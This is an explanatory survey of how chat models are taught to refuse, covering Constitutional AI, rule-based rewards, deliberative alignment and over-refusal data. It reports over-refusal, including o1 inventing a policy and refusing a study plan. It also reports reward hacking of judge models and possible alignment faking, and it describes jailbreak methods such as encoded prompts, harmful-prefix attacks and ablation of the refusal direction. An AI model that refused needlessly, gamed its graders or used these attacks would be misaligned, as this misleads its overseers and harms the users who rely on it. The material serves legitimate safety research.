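In a separate test of helpful conversation, evaluators had no significant preference between the two kinds of feedback. The AI labels cost less than a tenth as much. On this evidence, they are a good substitute for human labels, but the harmlessness figures don't measure over-refusal, since an evasive reply also counts as harmless.

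Lee and colleagues found that the labelling model's choices were consistently closer to human judgements when it reasoned first. They also tried removing the reward model. Instead, a model rated each new reply from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, and the average rating, weighted by the probability of each number, became the reward. For summaries and helpful conversation, this worked at least as well as training a reward model on AI labels. It also avoids the problem of a reward model becoming outdated as the assistant's replies change.

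AI feedback is less reliable when a small model has to supply its own. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025), a replication on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, reports a 40% improvement in harmlessness and a 9% loss of helpfulness. The model's revisions made poor training data, and its output degenerated, a failure known as model collapse.

### Breaking a refusal into yes-or-no statements

An instruction to choose the less harmful reply leaves the definition of harm to the judging model. OpenAI wanted to specify which requests a model should refuse and how it should word the refusal. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early version of OpenAI's approach, in which GPT-4 classified replies using a written rubric. The model in training received extra reward for refusing prompts known to be harmful and for answering prompts known to be safe.

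Mu and colleagues published a more detailed version in 2024, called rule-based rewards. They argued that human raters may fall back on personal biases when instructions are too vague. In one of their experiments, some raters preferred replies about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which is of little use to people in other countries.

The rules assign each request one of three response types. In a hard refusal, the model briefly apologises and says that it cannot help. In a soft refusal, used for requests about self-harm, it also acknowledges the user's feelings. In the third type, it complies. The researchers then broke these descriptions into 21 propositions, such as "contains a short apology", "criticises the user" and "contains disallowed content". A grader model answers yes or no to each proposition, and the probability it gives to "yes" is used as a score between 0 and 1.

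Models are better at answering these narrow questions than at applying a long policy all at once, but the grader still has to be capable. The largest grader averaged 93.6% accuracy on the propositions, and the smallest averaged 43.8%. The researchers labelled 518 replies by hand to tune the grading prompts.

The total reward for answer y to prompt x is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) + Σ wᵢ · φᵢ(x, y)

Here r is the score from an ordinary reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness, φᵢ is the grader's probability for feature i, and wᵢ is the weight of that feature. The features include the propositions and five broader classes, ranging from an ideal reply to one with disallowed content. The probability of each class is the product of the probabilities of the propositions that define it, rescaled.

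### A refusal that loses points for its tone

In one experiment, Mu and colleagues set the class weights by hand: 1 for an ideal reply, 1/3 for an acceptable reply with stylistic flaws, −1/3 for an unacceptable or illogical reply, and −1 for disallowed content. The table applies these weights to a request for how to make a bomb, using invented helpfulness scores and grader probabilities.

| Reply | Helpfulness score | Grader's verdict | Rule-based reward | Total |
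|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry, I can't help with that." | 0.4 | 95% ideal, 5% acceptable | 0.97 | 1.37 |
| A refusal that calls the request reprehensible | 1.0 | 10% acceptable, 90% unacceptable | −0.27 | 0.73 |
| Working instructions | 1.5 | 100% disallowed | −1.00 | 0.50 |

By helpfulness score alone, the instructions would rank first and the short refusal last. The judgemental refusal contains nothing dangerous, but it gets 90% × (−1/3) + 10% × 1/3 = −0.27 from the rules and ends up well below the polite one.

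In their main experiments, the researchers fitted the weights to data. For each prompt, a model wrote an ideal reply, two flawed ones and one that broke the rules, so the correct ranking was known in advance. For every pair in which reply w should rank above reply l, the loss is

max(0, 1 + R(x, l) − R(x, w))

The loss is zero once the better reply scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. In the example, the polite refusal scores only 0.63 higher than the judgemental one, so the loss is 0.37 and fitting adjusts the weights to widen the gap. Each response type has only about 20 weights, so the fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. Fitted weights generally led to fewer needless refusals than hand-set weights, though hand-set weights could make the model safer.

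### Fewer needless refusals, but more unsafe answers

The human-feedback baseline used the same safety prompts, labelled by annotators who had worked with similar instructions for months. The table compares the largest models. Members of the research team judged the replies for the first two columns without knowing which model had written each one. Automatic graders judged the replies for the last column, which uses harmful prompts from real users.

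| Training | Unsafe replies | Over-refusals | Unsafe replies to real users' harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 30.7% |
| Human safety labels | 0% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Rule-based rewards | 2.7% | 3.0% | 4.0% |

Rule-based rewards cut over-refusals by four-fifths relative to human labels. For example, when a user asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball, the model trained on human labels refused and the rule-based one answered. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes the two models' safety as comparable, which is generous, since the rule-based model's rate of harmful answers was 4.0%, about 20 times the human-label model's 0.2%. A developer that considers one harmful answer much worse than one needless refusal might still choose the human-label model.

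Part of the gain comes from applying the rules directly. When the model in training refuses a safe request, the grader penalises the refusal immediately. With human labels, the penalty depends on the comparisons including enough low-rated refusals. Rules can also correct errors in an existing reward model. In a smaller model, adding the rule-based reward to a reward model trained on human safety labels lowered over-refusals by 16 percentage points.

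The method suits behaviour that people can define in simple statements, and Mu and colleagues expected it to be harder to apply to qualities such as how good an essay is. The grader's faults also affect the reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses a judge model's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. If the judge favours long or flattering replies, a model can raise its reward by writing them, without improving its answers.

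### Where the text of the rules goes

Neither method trains the assistant on the text of the rules. In the first stage of Constitutional AI, the principles appear in the instructions for critiques and revisions, and the researchers remove those instructions before fine-tuning. In the second stage, only the feedback model receives the principles, and the assistant learns from the resulting scores. The assistant's training data also excludes any argument the feedback model generates about the two replies. With rule-based rewards, the rules appear only in the grader's prompts. One of the 21 propositions the grader checks is that a reply refers to a policy, law or ethical code, and this counts against the reply.

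An assistant trained in either way has to infer the rules from rewards and examples, a limitation that OpenAI later addressed with deliberative alignment.

By 2026, both companies had moved on from these designs. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 by combining deliberative alignment with a reward that multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. Claude uses this document to write training data and rank replies, and Anthropic now also trains Claude on constitutional documents. The two lines of work have begun to merge. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) turns parts of Claude's constitution into separate grading criteria with adjustable weights, much like the propositions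 in rule-based rewards.

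## Why refusals learned from preferences misfire

Chat models trained on human preferences sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous and answer harmful requests that arrive in an unusual form. One explanation for both mistakes is that, during safety training, a model can earn its reward by reacting to features that usually accompany harm, such as certain words, without assessing the harm itself. It then refuses harmless requests that have those features and answers harmful requests that lack them. A related explanation is that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer, so the rest has little protection of its own.

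### Harmless requests that sound harmful

XSTest's safe prompts fall into ten types. With its original system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), Llama 2 did worst on prompts that used violent words in a safe setting, such as a video game. Röttger and colleagues found that it fully refused 24 of these 25 prompts and partially refused the other. GPT-4's refusals were concentrated in questions about the private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number, and it fully refused 52% of them.

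System prompts had a large effect on refusals. Removing Llama 2's system prompt cut its full refusals of safe prompts from 38% to 14%. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model without a system prompt fully refused only 0.8% of the safe prompts, but only 23.5% of the unsafe ones. Adding a safety instruction raised those figures to 9.6% and 87.5%.

Röttger and colleagues attribute the needless refusals to "lexical overfitting", or excessive sensitivity to particular words. They suspected that words such as "killing" had appeared mostly in harmful requests during safety training, but they could not check this because Meta has not published the training data. Some replies also don't fit this explanation well. When asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, Llama 2 mentioned the safe context but still refused, declining to advise on harming people "whether in a video game or in real life".

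*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) examines how refusals spread during training by estimating how strongly training on one prompt changes a model's output on another. Toxic prompts and harmless prompts that look toxic were closely linked throughout safety training. Refusals spread even to ordinary prompts, where the probability of refusal reached about 10% in the early and middle phases.

Harmless wording can trigger a refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removed the explicitly harmful words from harmful training prompts and kept the rest. The models' internal activations for the remaining text were closer to those for harmless requests they refused than to those for harmless requests they answered. A model trained to refuse requests for a step-by-step guide to forging passports might therefore become more likely to refuse requests for other step-by-step guides.

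### Over-refusal in 2026

XSTest's original scores are for models from 2023. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested six newer models in August 2026. The table shows how often each model wrote a refusal to a harmless prompt, counting a response as a refusal only if two judge models agreed that it was one. FalseReject is another set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

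| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench, hard subset | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

XSTest now barely distinguishes these models, while the harder sets still show large differences. The table also leaves out requests that a separate filter stopped. For Opus 5, Anthropic's filter blocked another 17.4% of the OR-Bench prompts, nearly three times as many as the model itself refused, and retraining the model would not remove those blocks.

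Refusal rates can be much higher in particular subjects. On the biology research prompts in *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% of the time and Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% of the time. Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time even on the benign prompts, although there were only 12, each tried five times. Developers may deliberately accept some refusals of benign prompts.

Sensitivity to words also explains less about the newer models. Jordan took 265 requests for usable material, such as instructions or scripts, that a model had refused in some attempts and answered in others. Rewriting them as requests for an explanation of the same topic removed the refusals in 263 cases. If the topic alone had caused the refusals, many should have remained, so the models seem to respond at least partly to what a person could do with the answer.

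### Harmful requests that safety training missed

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work, which they call competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because a chat model learns to predict text and follow instructions as well as to avoid harm. A prompt can make these aims conflict, so that a refusal would break an instruction or be an unlikely continuation of the text. On 32 harmful prompts, GPT-4 gave harmful answers 25% of the time under one set of conflicting instructions, and never when the researchers reversed those instructions.

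Mismatched generalisation occurs because pretraining covers far more languages, formats and writing styles than safety training does, so a model can understand a harmful request in a form that it never learned to refuse. In one test, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of prompts written in a common text encoding. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, mainly because it could not make sense of the text.

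For both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each of 32 prompts. On 317 further prompts, at least one attack succeeded 96% of the time for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude. Claude resisted every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it against them, but other kinds of attack still worked. These results are from 2023 and do not describe current models.

Wei and colleagues argue that larger models and more data will not solve either problem. RLHF penalises drift from the starting model, and InstructGPT's training also rewarded the prediction of pretraining text, so the safety objective had to compete with both. Mismatched generalisation may get worse as models understand more kinds of input. The argument is plausible, but the researchers could test it only indirectly because they had no access to the models' parameters or training data.

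In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to refuse harmful requests using SFT alone, then examined its internal activations. Familiar harmful requests were clearly separate from helpful ones, but unfamiliar jailbreaks were mixed in with the helpful requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* found the reverse error, in which harmless requests lay close to material the model had learned to refuse.

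Wang and colleagues argue that their model had the knowledge to resist the jailbreaks but failed to use it. They sampled up to 128 answers to each prompt and counted an attack as a failure if any answer was safe. By this measure, attack success fell by an average of 60%. But the test is very lenient, because a model that gave harmful answers 96% of the time would still produce at least one safe answer in 128 attempts on more than 99% of prompts. The result shows that the model could produce safe answers, but it is weak evidence that the model recognised the attacks.

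### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such an opening alone. They started the answers of pretrained models without safety training with "I apologize, but I cannot", and the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Google's Gemma.

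The likely reason is that, in ordinary writing, someone who starts by refusing rarely goes on to comply. A pretrained model has already learned this pattern, so safety training can achieve a lot just by making the model more likely to open with a refusal. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports a similar effect on XSTest, where short openings changed how often the pretrained model Olmo-3-7B refused.

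To find out whether real safety training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues paired the 330 instructions with harmful answers. At each position k in an answer, they compared the predictions of the chat model π with those of the pretrained model π₀:

d(k) = KL(π(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ‖ π₀(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁))

Here x is the instruction and y₁ … yₖ₋₁ is the harmful answer before position k. The dot stands for every possible next token, so d(k) measures how far safety training has changed the model's prediction at position k. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that, whereas it would have stayed high if training had discouraged harmful text throughout the answer. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

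Once a harmful answer has begun, a shallowly trained model therefore continues it much as the pretrained model would. The attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50% as Qi and colleagues lengthened the harmful opening. Further training also removed the protection easily. Six updates on harmful examples raised the attack success rate against Llama 2 from 1.5% to 87.9%.

A model may represent harm internally even when it fails to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that harmful content becomes easier to detect in a model's activations as an answer gets longer, even when the model keeps writing it.

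### Why training changes the opening most

Qi and colleagues suggest different reasons why SFT and RLHF give a model little practice at recovering from a harmful opening. People who write SFT examples would hardly ever start a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it. In RLHF, once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening to recover from.

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues attribute the pattern to how language models generate text, with each token depending on the tokens before it. Parameters that affect early tokens therefore also receive training signals from many later predictions, while a late token contributes little beyond its own prediction. The researchers argue that this holds for SFT, RLHF and DPO. In their measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between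 the chat model and the pretrained model fell from about 1.8 at the start of an answer to about 0.5 within 20 tokens.

They then lowered the probability, throughout the answer, of tokens that were more likely under the pretrained model than under the chat model. This cut the success rate of attacks that supply a harmful opening from 47.5% to 0.2%. The tokens were mostly punctuation and formatting, and few were openly harmful words. The experiment shows that changing later predictions can protect a model, but it does not confirm the explanation of why training did not change them.

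A simple calculation illustrates this concentration. In SFT, the loss at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. This loss pushes up the token's score, before scores are converted to probabilities, with a strength of 1 − p. If a pretrained model gives "Sorry" a 2% chance of opening the answer, the push is 0.98. If it gives the next word of a refusal already under way a 95% chance, the push is 0.05, about a twentieth as strong.

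In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a theorem that covers both SFT and DPO. The theorem assumes that, after the first few tokens, the pretrained model assigns a probability close to 1 to each next token. In their measurements on two Llama models, these probabilities rose sharply after the opening, but to nearer 0.5 than 1. At 0.5 the theorem's bound is too loose to guarantee any concentration, so the theorem describes an idealised version of what happens in real models.

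In *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, Young (2026) derives the training signal at each position when training penalises harm in the whole answer. The signal is the covariance between the harm expected from the answer so far and the direction in which the parameters would move to make the chosen token more likely. Once the text has settled whether the answer is harmful, later tokens don't change the expected harm, so the covariance is zero and the model learns nothing from those positions. This would be true whether people or a model judged the harm.

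### One direction in the model's activations

Refusals also depend on a surprisingly simple internal signal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. The researchers averaged these activations over harmful instructions and over harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other:

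r = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

The result r is a direction in the space of activations. Removing this direction made the models stop refusing most harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Both kinds of mistake can therefore come from the same internal quantity being too weak or too strong.

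The direction is only part of the mechanism. Llama 2 7B with the direction removed had an attack success rate on HarmBench of 79.9% without a system prompt, but only 22.6% with its default one. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two later findings that complicate the original account. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal and showed that a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

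*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for lack of ability or missing information. Each category had its own direction, but strengthening or weakening any of them produced much the same trade-off between proper and needless refusals. This supports the idea that missed and needless refusals are linked, even if one direction is too simple a description of refusal.

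### Whether refusals depend on reasoning

If refusals rest on simple cues, damaging a model's ability to reason should leave its refusals mostly intact. Hu, Datla and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B chat models in *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (ICLR 2026). They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell safe answers from unsafe ones and, on reasoning problems, true answers from false ones. They then disabled 10% of the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in the first 11 layers, choosing those whose activations best predicted the answers to the reasoning problems.

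The reasoning probes fell to about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, while the safety probes stayed close to 100%. Hu and colleagues conclude that refusals do not depend on reasoning, and report that safety and reasoning benchmarks showed the same pattern.

The evidence supports the weaker claim that these models can distinguish obviously harmful content from harmless content without much reasoning. It provides less evidence about disguised requests, where reasoning would matter most. A probe shows what information is present in a model's activations, but that information may not affect whether the model refuses. The reasoning probes were also poor, with accuracy near 50% in the first 11 layers and only just above 60% later, so the researchers chose the heads where there was little reasoning to detect.

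### Is preference training to blame?

Both preference training and supervised training produce shallow refusals. Six of the 13 models that Arditi and colleagues studied had learned to refuse through fine-tuning without preference optimisation, and a single direction controlled refusals in those models as well. Wang and colleagues trained a model without preference data, and it still failed on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

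These models were trained to give similar short refusals. In the XSTest results, nearly all of GPT-4's full refusals were some form of "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." The same sentence can answer a request for malware or for a forged prescription. A model can therefore learn to produce it without learning why either request is harmful, whether it is trained to copy example refusals or trained on comparisons in which the refusal is preferred.

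Changing the training examples, without changing the type of training, can teach a model to refuse even after it has started a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. When Bach and colleagues tested this approach on Llama 2 7B, attacks that supply a harmful opening succeeded 0.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% for the original chat model. The success rate of an automated attack that searches for effective wording fell from 51.0% to 1.6%.

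Preference training can also affect later parts of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that introduces the training data in stages. Between tokens 20 and 100, the staged version suppressed unsafe text an average of 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO across three models. Both versions learned from preferences, so the preference signal alone cannot explain why standard DPO had a weaker effect on these tokens.

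The comparison by Janiak and colleagues showed that the choice of algorithm still matters. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) also links training methods to differences in the internal circuits behind refusals. But a developer who replaced human preferences with supervised examples of the same short refusals would probably get many of the same mistakes.

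## Deliberative alignment, step by step

OpenAI designed deliberative alignment to reduce needless refusals and harmful answers. In the December 2024 paper that introduced it, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues trace many of these mistakes to earlier safety training, under which chat models had to respond immediately, even when a request was complicated, and had to infer the safety standard from large sets of labelled examples.

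OpenAI used deliberative alignment for its o-series reasoning models, including o1. Its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reports the same for o3 and o4-mini. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) also lists gpt-oss-20b, whose parameters anyone can download, among the models aligned this way.

### From a request to a training example

The process starts with a reasoning model that OpenAI has trained only to be helpful, without any safety data. OpenAI also needs a collection of prompts, each with a safety category such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and a written specification for each category. Building the training examples then takes four steps:

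1. Take a prompt x and put the specification S for its category in the system prompt. Yuan and colleagues explain that the model also gets an instruction to consult the specification, decide whether to comply or refuse, and answer accordingly.
2. Have the helpful-only model write a chain of thought T, which refers to the rules, and an answer A.
3. Have a judge model that also has S score the result, and discard examples with low scores.
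4. Delete S and the added instruction, which leaves the original prompt, the reasoning and the answer.

Suppose a parent asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. The request is harmless, but the answer could also help someone make a poisonous gas, so the request falls into a restricted category. Suppose also that the rules for this category allow safety warnings but forbid instructions for producing toxic gas on purpose.

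In one sample, the model reasons that the parent wants to avoid an accident, that the rules allow warnings, and that a useful warning has to name the products. It answers that mixing bleach with ammonia or acidic cleaners is dangerous and recommends fresh air if someone has mixed them by mistake. In another sample, the model reasons that the question concerns toxic gas, cites the rule against producing it, and refuses. The judge should keep the first sample and discard the second because it misapplies the rule.

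The filter can change the balance of the data. If 30% of the model's samples for this prompt are refusals, and the judge passes 10% of the refusals and 95% of the answers, refusals make up 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.665), or about 4%, of the remaining examples. But the judge can only choose among the samples it gets. If it misreads a rule in the same way as the model that wrote the samples, the mistake goes into the training data.

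People write the specifications, but nobody has to write or label the reasoning and answers. Guan and colleagues consider this important because, as a model's abilities improve, fewer people are qualified to label its answers. They would reserve human experts for evaluation.

### Fine-tuning without the rules in the prompt

OpenAI next fine-tunes the helpful-only model on the filtered examples. The SFT loss for one example is

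loss = −log π(T | x) − log π(A | x, T)

The term with T trains the model to produce the reasoning, and the term with A trains it to give an answer that follows from that reasoning. The rules appear in T but are no longer in the prompt, so the model can predict T well only if it has learned their content. Researchers call this context distillation because it trains a model to behave as it did with certain text in its context, after that text is removed.

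Once the model is in use, nobody labels each request with a category either. The model has to recognise which rules apply and recall them, and it can get them wrong. For its *o1 System Card* (2024), OpenAI used a monitor to check about 100,000 responses from o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, for deception, and 0.17% were flagged. In about half of the flagged cases, the model had made up a policy and withheld information because of it.

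In the system card's example, a user wanted a study plan for a university application. The model reasoned that writing one would amount to academic "doping" and refused. The monitor checked for deception, so its figures don't measure how often the model misremembered a real rule.

### Reinforcement learning on the answer alone

The fine-tuned model then practises on safety prompts without the specification. It writes its own reasoning and answer, and the same judge scores the result against the rules. This time, however, the judge does not see the reasoning. If J is the judge's score, the reward is

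R = J(x, A, S)

Suppose the model responds to the parent's question in three ways. A refusal scores 0.2, a bare list of products scores 0.7, and a list with advice on what to do after an accident scores 0.9. The average is 0.6. A typical reinforcement learning algorithm would change the parameters in proportion to

(R − 0.6) × ∇[log π(T | x) + log π(A | x, T)]

where ∇ is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make that response more likely. The refusal gets a weight of −0.4, the bare list +0.1 and the fuller list +0.3. The formula includes T, so the reasoning that led to the refusal also becomes less likely, even though the judge never read it. Reinforcement learning therefore still shapes the chain of thought, but only through the answers it leads to.

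If the judge also scored the reasoning, the model could earn reward by writing reasoning that the judge rated highly, even if it had nothing to do with the model's answer. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a school that grades pupils' reflections on how they did their homework, so the pupils describe diligent research and leave out that they used Wikipedia. In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, describes a later version of the method and likewise says that scoring the reasoning risks teaching the model to trick the grader.

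The judge does use the reasoning to filter the fine-tuning data. The risk is smaller there, because the filter works on finished samples and the model in training cannot try different wordings to see which score best. The table shows access to the rules and the reasoning at each stage.

| Stage | Are the rules in the model's prompt? | What does the judge see? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing examples | Yes | No judge |
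| Filtering examples | Not applicable | Request, rules, reasoning and answer |
| Supervised fine-tuning | No | No judge |
| Reinforcement learning | No | Request, rules and answer |
| Ordinary use | No | No judge |

### What RLHF would teach from the same request

In RLHF, a rater would compare responses to the parent's question without giving a reason. If the rater chose the warning over a refusal, the chat model would become more likely to answer this question and others like it.

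Suppose another user asks which two cleaners give off the most poisonous fumes in a closed room. The question uses many of the same words as the parent's. Nothing in the parent's comparison distinguishes a warning from a recipe, so the reward model might learn that lists of chemicals are acceptable, or that mentioning a child makes a request safe.

The reasoning in the deliberative example states the difference explicitly. It includes the rule, the feature of the request that matters under that rule, and the conclusion. The model learns to produce all three, which should help with the second question if the reasoning actually guides the answer.

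The example also depends on good rules. Anyone can claim to be a parent, so the specification has to state what the model may tell a person whose purpose it can't check. RLHF has an advantage in cases the rules don't cover, because a rater can still choose the better answer.

### How o1 compared with GPT-4o

The *o1 System Card* uses automatic graders to compare o1 with GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chat model at the time. It reports the share of each model's replies to harmful prompts that contained no unsafe content, and the share of harmless prompts that each model answered.

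| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, standard set | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful prompts, harder set | 71.3% | 92% |
| Toxic conversations from real users | 94.5% | 98% |
| Harmful prompts with images | 99% | 96% |
| Harmless prompts, standard set | 91% | 93% |
| Harmless prompts from XSTest | 92.4% | 94% |
| Harmless prompts with images | 48% | 96% |

The clearest safety gain is on the harder set, where unsafe replies fell from 28.7% to 8%. The evidence on over-refusal in text is much weaker. On XSTest's 250 safe prompts, the percentages correspond to 19 refusals by GPT-4o and 15 by o1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The earlier o1-preview refused only 6.

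When requests included images, o1 answered twice as many harmless ones as GPT-4o but gave unsafe replies to 4% of harmful ones, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. A developer expecting equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests would prefer GPT-4o's results only if it considered an unsafe reply more than 16 times as bad as a needless refusal.

OpenAI also tested the models on jailbreaks from ChatGPT traffic, human testers and StrongREJECT, and on known jailbreaks applied to its standard harmful prompts. It reports that the o1 models did significantly better than GPT-4o, especially on StrongREJECT. On StrongREJECT, OpenAI measured the model's safety against the most effective 10% of jailbreak techniques for each prompt. If three of 30 techniques work completely, the model scores zero on that prompt, even if it resists the other 27.

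OpenAI published o1's chain of thought for one jailbreak, the encoded request for untraceable payment methods. The model decoded the message, recognised a request for help evading the police, and recalled that its policy forbids this. It then considered the instruction to reply without printing the decoded text, concluded that the user was trying to trick it, and refused.

The attack used an unfamiliar format and an instruction that conflicts with refusing, the two weaknesses that Wei and colleagues had described in 2023. Reasoning let the model deal with both before it answered. The example shows how the method can work, but OpenAI chose it, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

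### Why o1 against GPT-4o does not isolate the method

The two models differ in much more than deliberative alignment. OpenAI trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason about difficult problems in general, and a model that works out what a user wants more accurately may also be better at spotting a disguised request. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, o1 did somewhat better when it had more time to reason (*On Deliberative Alignment*). This suggests that some of the gain comes from reasoning while answering, but o1 had already learned the rules before those tests, so they don't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of knowing the rules.

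The models also had other safety training. The *o1 System Card* says that o1 inherits OpenAI's earlier training in refusing harmful requests, and it mentions an RLHF step. The comparison is therefore not between a model with RLHF and one without it.

OpenAI also trained o1 to prioritize system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages. In one test, the system message told the model to act as a mathematics tutor without giving away the solution, and users tried to trick it into revealing the solution. GPT-4o resisted 33% of the time and o1 95%. This training may also have made o1 more resistant to other jailbreaks.

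The automatic graders also judged safety by OpenAI's policy, which o1 had been trained on directly. This is a fair test of whether o1 follows OpenAI's rules, but it is less fair for comparing o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, as OpenAI did in its published results, because their developers may have different rules.

A cleaner test would start from one model and vary only whether it learns the rules and whether it reasons. Developers can separate these choices. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, reasons before it answers, but *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* reports that the model's safety training used a reward model built from 106,000 prompts labeled safe or unsafe. Open reproductions of deliberative alignment have since made controlled comparisons possible outside OpenAI.

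### Removing a stage and leaving out kinds of prompt

OpenAI's paper includes better-controlled evidence from experiments that leave out a stage of the safety training. Guan and colleagues conclude that both stages help, because supervised fine-tuning gives the model a strong tendency to reason about safety and reinforcement learning refines that reasoning.

This supports the design as a whole but leaves the role of the rule text unclear, because leaving out the fine-tuning stage removes both the specification and the examples of careful reasoning. A model that practised thinking about harm without learning OpenAI's rules might keep much of the benefit.

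Guan and colleagues also report strong results on kinds of prompts that the safety training did not cover. Boaz Barak, one of the paper's authors, has given the example of a model that gets its safety training only in English and then applies it to other languages and to encoded text. This probably works because the model already learned to translate and decode in its earlier training. Its chain of thought can restate the request in plain words and then apply the rules, an intermediate step that RLHF does not provide.

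Models can apply rules to new formats more easily than they can judge an unclear purpose. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge remotely. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise, but cited its policy and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. They attribute this to the training goal, which made the model choose whether to comply or refuse based on the user's apparent intent. Reasoning about the rules did not help o3 here because both the rules and the reward focused on that choice.

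### The dispute over novelty

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, saw the core idea of Constitutional AI in deliberative alignment. In both methods, people write principles, a model uses them to produce or judge training examples, and the developer removes the principles before training on the results.

Barak replied that the two methods are fundamentally different, and compared them to fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. He argued that only deliberative alignment teaches the user-facing model what the rules say and how to apply them to a particular case.

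OpenAI also distinguishes its method from Self-Refine, in which a model improves its answer while responding. Self-Refine follows a fixed sequence of steps, and the model has not learned a safety specification it could consult.

Chan has a good case that the feedback comes from a similar source in both methods, since each relies on a model that applies written principles. Barak answers that the methods differ in what the developer keeps in the training example. Anthropic deleted the critique and kept the revised reply, while OpenAI keeps the reasoning and trains on it. This small change in procedure gives the model reasoning it can use when a request looks unlike anything in its training data. Both the encoded-text example and the results in other languages depend on this change.

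### Knowing the rules and wanting to follow them

Mowshowitz thinks deliberative alignment works well against jailbreaks because a model can detect most of them by working out what the user is really asking for. He adds that the jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests targeted models that did not reason this way, so attackers would probably develop new ones aimed at the chain of thought.

He writes that the method would "scare the hell out of me" as a developer's main alignment strategy. His main objection is that knowing the rules is different from following them the way their authors would want. Reasoning about the rules helps a model avoid mistakes if it already shares its developer's aims, but otherwise it could help the model find actions that satisfy the rules' wording and defeat their purpose.

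The training procedure adds to Mowshowitz's concern. It starts with a model trained only to be helpful, and a sufficiently capable one might try to protect that goal by appearing to accept the new rules. Models also write and score the examples, so further training could amplify an early error. People check the finished model, but he expects them to catch much the same problems they would catch with other methods.

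Astral Codex Ten treats a model that trains itself as less of a problem. The post compares it to the occultist Aleister Crowley, who gave up the word "I" by cutting himself with a razor whenever he said it. This worked because he could recognise the word, and a model that understands a specification can likewise recognise when an answer breaks it. On this view, the model does not have to want to comply at the start, because the reward changes its behaviour.

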